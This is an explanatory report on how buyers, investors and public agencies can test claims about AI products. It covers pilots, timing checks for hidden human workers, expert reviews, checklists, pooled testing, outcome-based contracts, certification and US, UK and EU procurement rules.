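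A delay alone does not prove that people are typing the answers, because real software also queues requests and many vendors limit how many a customer may send. The buyer should ask about the limit in advance and stay below it. A vendor could also use weak software for the sudden load and typists for everything else. The buyer can catch this by comparing error rates under heavy and light loads, which should be about the same for genuine software.

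Other checks cost almost nothing. The buyer can send invoices at night, or on a public holiday in a country where the vendor has contractors, from an account the vendor doesn't associate with the buyer. Some products can run on the customer's own computers with the internet connection switched off, which rules out outside help. In Britain and the EU, data protection law also requires a vendor to get a customer's permission before passing personal data to another company for processing, so the customer can ask for a list of these companies and look for outsourcing firms.

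There is little record of anyone using these checks, though reports about Nate suggest that timing an order placed from a stranger's account would have worked. The checks matter more to investors than to some customers. Investors are paying for software that can grow without hiring, so relying on typists undermines the case for the company. A customer may be content with typists if the invoices are accurate, unless the invoices are confidential or the price is too low to last.

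### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI has tried a similar approach on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the method, which is to choose regular tasks, see how well AI does them, and check again as AI improves. According to Hong and colleagues, the researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed every task in the first attempt, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Later versions cover more of the organisation's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and staff grade the results by the standards they apply to each other's work.

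In Hong's November 2026 test, even the two models at the top of Epoch's benchmark index fell short of the standard for employees. A buyer who chose either model for its index score would still have needed staff to check and correct its work.

A test built from other people's work may not help much either. In the same month, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and trading, although the model was weak at software engineering. A company that wants a model for invoices can't rely on that ranking or on Epoch's results, because neither test used its invoices.

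Scores based on a few tasks are also uncertain. If the 11 tasks in Epoch's October test counted equally, doing one perfectly instead of failing it completely would raise a model's average by about nine points. Scores for open-ended work also depend on who marks it, and a marker who knows which model wrote an answer may favour that answer.

Marking a pilot's results by hand is slow, but using an AI model that is also being tested could bias the marks, because it may favour answers like its own. The largest part of the work is writing down, for each task, what a good result must contain. A buyer needs to do this only once, and it is useful even if no AI passes, because managers often discover that they had never agreed on these requirements.

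### Outside reviewers and site visits

Buyers cannot test some products themselves because they have no way to tell whether the results are right. An employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have done, for example, so a pilot of a hiring tool can't show whether it was right to reject them. The buyer then needs someone who can judge how the vendor built and tested the product.

A hired specialist might spend a week reading the technical documents, asking where the training data came from, and checking that it did not include the vendor's test cases. At £1,000 a day this costs £5,000, which is a lot for a small software contract but very little for an investor putting in millions. A specialist should spot an impossible task, such as detecting criminality from a face, within an hour. Vendors can block the review by claiming that the details are secret, though a confidentiality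 agreement usually solves this. They can also recommend a reviewer who hopes for more work from them.

Experts are better at finding faults in a test than at predicting how useful a product will be. In METR's trial, machine learning specialists predicted the result less accurately than the programmers doing the work. An investor should therefore ask an expert reviewer whether the vendor's evidence supports its claim, and use a pilot to estimate the savings.

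A site visit is useful if the visitor chooses what to look at. An investor learns more from the live record of completed jobs for a day picked at random than from a prepared presentation, and the vendor cannot easily rewrite that record while the visitor waits. Pictures are a poor substitute, because American adults spot images from recent AI models only 54% of the time, close to chance, according to a finding listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Neither the Chinese study of AI talk nor the phone data on venture investors' meetings can show whether site visits help investors judge a product.

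### Why a checklist needs an expert

Public agencies often use checklists because they have few experts. Zick and colleagues object that answering the checklists' technical questions also takes an expert. The World Economic Forum's checklist, for example, requires a log of how the developers trained and tested the system, but a purchasing officer will not know what the log should contain.

The researchers had a Harvard laboratory look for ways a vendor could follow the wording of that checklist while defeating its purpose. Most of the tricks involved reading a requirement narrowly. For example, the officer would see a complete answer if a vendor claimed that its tool for scoring cancers is too complex to explain, even though a simple model would often be just as accurate. The same would be true if a vendor listed the age, sex and race of the patients behind a tool that decides who gets a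 vaccine first, but left out how many had weak immune systems.

Correct figures can also mislead. Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending is wrong about 100 of 1,000 white defendants and 100 of 1,000 black defendants, making it 90% accurate for both groups. If it wrongly rates those white defendants as low risk and those black defendants as high risk, it is plainly discriminatory. A non-expert who sees the accuracy for each group will probably conclude that the tool is fair.

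The objection is strong for questions about how a system works, but much weaker for questions about results. A clerk can check without an expert whether the software read 285 of 300 invoices correctly. Zick and colleagues also accept that a checklist can show purchasing staff what they don't know, so that they call for help. It makes sense for buyers to count results themselves wherever the right answer is available, and to use experts for cases where it isn't.

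The best-known evidence on checklists comes from surgery. After eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of operations. When all the hospitals in Ontario had to adopt checklists, researchers found no significant fall in deaths. Trained surgical teams used the checklists in both cases, so even experts don't always benefit from one.

AI checklists often require a person to make the final decision. But Zick and colleagues note that people lean too heavily on a system's recommendations, sometimes just to save effort. A buyer can measure this by planting 59 wrong recommendations among the real ones. If staff catch all 59, they probably miss fewer than 5% of such errors. If they catch only 20, they are approving most of the wrong recommendations.

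Some governments have set up expert units to help agencies buy AI. Officials told Zick and colleagues that it was hard to get agencies to ask for help, and that the units could seek them out only because agencies bought few AI systems a year. Nobody certifies the experts, so an agency that can't judge a product may also be unable to judge the person it hires to assess it.

### Buyers who pool what they know

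The GovAI Coalition, which produced the AI FactSheet, has grown to more than 600 public bodies, according to Kuehnert and colleagues. Because of its shared register, members don't each have to send a vendor the same questions, but each still has to judge the answers. Two researchers read and scored all 39 forms in the study. A coalition could do the same once and share the scores, at very little cost to each member.

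Members could also pool their tests. One small city that tries the software on 15 invoices learns little, but twenty cities that each try 15 have 300 results, enough to rule out a 1% failure rate if the software handles them all correctly. If members must contribute results before they can read other people's, they also have less reason to wait for somebody else to pay for the test.

The cities' records differ, so a good average can hide a failure in one city. Fifteen cases are too few to reveal that failure, so a city with unusual invoices still needs a larger test of its own. Pooling also spreads mistakes, because if 600 agencies rely on one careless review, they will all repeat its errors. Vendors may also share less with a group that publishes results. Many already disclose little in the FactSheets, where competitors can read their answers.

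### AI tools for due diligence

Investors increasingly use AI to check start-ups. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 people between May and December 2025, all at venture capital firms that already used AI a lot. These firms' AI tools turn pitch decks, call transcripts and accounts into searchable records. Some tools compare a company's claims with public and private data and look for signs of fraud. Others turn a start-up's sales records into retention curves, which show how many customers are still paying after six months or a year.

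Retention is useful evidence about feasibility, since customers seldom keep paying for software that obviously fails. It is weaker evidence for credence goods, whose customers don't notice when they fail. If the founder supplied the sales records, the retention figures also depend on the founder's honesty. AllHere's allegedly invented contracts, for example, would have shown its investors high retention. A tool that compares the founder's claims with outside sources is less vulnerable to false records, although it still can't show whether the product works.

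Some firms have an AI critic read each investment memo and point out weak arguments or missing evidence before the partners meet. This is cheap and seems sensible, but several firms that tried giving AI a non-binding vote found it too agreeable or too fragile to give an independent opinion. Two unusual firms go much further. One invests only when two partners and its model all approve, and the other has no investment committee and joins deals that other investors lead.

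Some founders add words to their websites and profiles that they think screening tools look for, according to Hellmann and colleagues. Some investors treat this as resourcefulness, while others add checks. *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop* (Robbins, 2026) reports that by November 2026, venture investors were judging founders by how they used AI in their emails and pitch decks. That may filter out lazy founders, but investors can learn little about the software from a well-written email.

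The interviewees came from firms at the forefront of AI use, and the study did not compare the firms' returns. So far there is no good evidence that AI tools help investors avoid products that don't work. The tools' clearest benefit is speed, and an investor could use the hours saved to test the product.

### Payment by results and staged funding

A vendor knows more about its product than the customer does, so the customer can learn something from the terms the vendor will accept. Suppose the customer offers 42p for each invoice the software reads correctly and charges the vendor £1 for each mistake. The software costs the vendor 30p an invoice to run. At 95% accuracy, the vendor earns about 5p an invoice (0.95 × 0.42 − 0.05 × 1 − 0.30). At 70% accuracy, it loses about 31p. It breaks even at about 92%, so a vendor that expects to do worse will refuse. Accepting the terms is the kind of signal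 Spence described, because it costs a bad vendor much more than a good one.

The offer is better at screening out vendors who exaggerate than vendors who are over-optimistic. A founder who sincerely but wrongly expects 95% will sign, lose money and perhaps go bankrupt, leaving the customer without software. An honest vendor will also want to charge more for taking the risk.

Results are easy to game if the contract defines them badly. The vendor could return every difficult invoice as unreadable and collect 42p for each of the others, so the company has to count how many it refuses. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has charged $0.99 for each enquiry its AI agent resolves. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, though some of those customers may have given up. In Britain's Work Programme, which from 2011 paid contractors largely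 for getting unemployed people into lasting jobs, evaluators found that contractors concentrated on the people easiest to place.

Investors can limit their losses by paying in stages. Suppose a fund wants to invest £3 million in each of ten AI companies, and six have products that can't do the task. If it pays each company £500,000 first and the rest only if its product passes a test, it loses £3 million on those six instead of £18 million. The investor must choose the test cases and keep them secret, because engineers who know the cases will work on those and neglect everything else. But a founder with enough money for a year may prefer a rival fund that pays the whole sum at once, and a founder who is close to missing a milestone has a strong reason to fake it.

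### Certificates and legal liability

An independent certificate could save each buyer from running a separate test, but many certificates don't cover performance. ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI standard, covers how a company manages its AI work, so a vendor can meet it even if its software misreads one invoice in five. The buyer should ask which version of the product the certifier tested, on what data, and what result would have counted as a failure.

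Vendors usually hire their own certifiers, which gives the certifiers a reason to be lenient. Economists including Esther Duflo tested a remedy for this problem among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Similar rules would make certificates for AI products more credible. But AI products change more often than factories do, and a certificate may mean little once the vendor has replaced the underlying model.

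Buyers can also make the vendor's claims legally binding. Standard software contracts often state that the written contract is the entire agreement, so a salesperson's claim of 95% accuracy may have no legal force. They also often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. A buyer can insist that the contract include the promised accuracy, the test that will measure it, and a right to leave with a refund if the product falls short. A vendor that refuses to put in writing a number it has quoted for months may doubt that number itself.

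Liability protects a buyer only if the vendor can pay. The Los Angeles school district, for example, could recover little from a company that was collapsing. Stricter liability may also lead vendors to make vaguer claims, because they can't be sued over a figure they never published. It would work best if buyers also treated a missing figure as a bad sign.

### Public purchasing rules

The main American federal rules come from two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. M-25-22 covers AI contracts that agencies have advertised since autumn 2025. Agencies should specify the performance they need, avoid depending on a single vendor and, where practicable, test the proposed products before choosing one. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. They must test "high-impact" systems, which can affect people's rights or safety, before deployment and monitor them afterwards.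 They had until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place. An agency that can't see a vendor's model or data can submit its own queries and examine the answers, much as in the pilot described above.

Another memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies still have to check whether a model can do the work they need.

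Britain has no special law on public purchases of AI. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025 and covers most public bodies outside Scotland, buyers can design their own competitions and include a trial stage. For most contracts above £5 million, the buyer must set at least three performance indicators and assess the supplier against them at least once a year. The government's guidance on AI, including its 2025 *AI Playbook*, does not require departments to run pilots.

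The EU's general purchasing directives apply to AI, and the AI Act adds duties for sellers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding on welfare benefits. Vendors must test these systems and state their accuracy in the instructions. For most such uses, the vendor assesses its own compliance, so the accuracy figure doesn't show that anyone outside the company has checked the system. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. A public body buying now should require the test results in the contract, because the law may not yet oblige the vendor to produce them. The EU also publishes voluntary model contract clauses for AI.

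Rules that depend on the price of a contract can miss important purchases. Zick and colleagues describe a welfare case-management system that used AI to decide which claims staff would look at first. It escaped an AI review because the agency had not set out to buy AI. The American memoranda have similar gaps. M-25-22 does not cover AI built into common commercial products such as word processors, and M-25-21 exempts some limited pilots. Duties under the EU AI Act depend on how a system is used, so a low price does not exempt it. But the Act makes an exception for systems that only prepare a decision, and a vendor might argue that sorting claims is just preparation. Purchasing rules miss most government AI in Brazil because agencies there develop most of it themselves.

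Most of these rules are too new for anyone to know whether they lead to better purchases. The interviews with American cities suggest that the rules will have little effect where reviewers can only advise.

### What checking costs

Investors may not have time to check a product fully before the best deals close. People at venture firms told Hellmann and colleagues that slower firms now miss fast-moving deals, and in 2021 some investors were offering terms within 48 hours. That is too little time for a full pilot but enough for a small test. Twenty cases are too few to prove that a product is good, but they can quickly expose a bad one. A product that is right half the time would get 18 or more out of 20 about once in 5,000 attempts. An investor can run that test in an afternoon, make a small first investment, and run a longer test before the next payment.

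Fixed costs fall hardest on small vendors. A £50,000 certificate takes a quarter of a vendor's yearly revenue if that revenue is £200,000, but only 0.5% if it is £10 million. If every customer demands its own certificate, the market may end up with fewer vendors, whose products are not necessarily better. Pooled tests would help because a small vendor would go through one test instead of twenty.

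Each check also rejects some good products. If a buyer applies five independent checks and each wrongly fails a good product 5% of the time, 23% of good products fail at least one. The buyer can reduce this share by dropping checks that duplicate each other, or by letting vendors retry a failed check on new cases. Retries also give bad products another chance to pass, so the buyer should decide in advance how many to allow.

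Finally, test results go out of date. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, to the standard of a paid professional. When it first appeared, the best AI agent managed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a later figure of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, partly because of better software around the model. A client who ruled out AI for such work based on the first figure would now be wrong about roughly one project in six.

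Buyers should keep the test cases from a pilot so that they can use them on later models. Most of the work in a pilot is choosing the invoices and working out the right answers, so repeating it on a new model takes little more than marking the results. The same invoices can be reused as long as the vendor has not kept copies. A buyer who rejects a product should set a date to test it again. Any purchase contract should let the customer repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, because an update can make the software worse at that customer's invoices even if it raises the vendor's benchmark scores.
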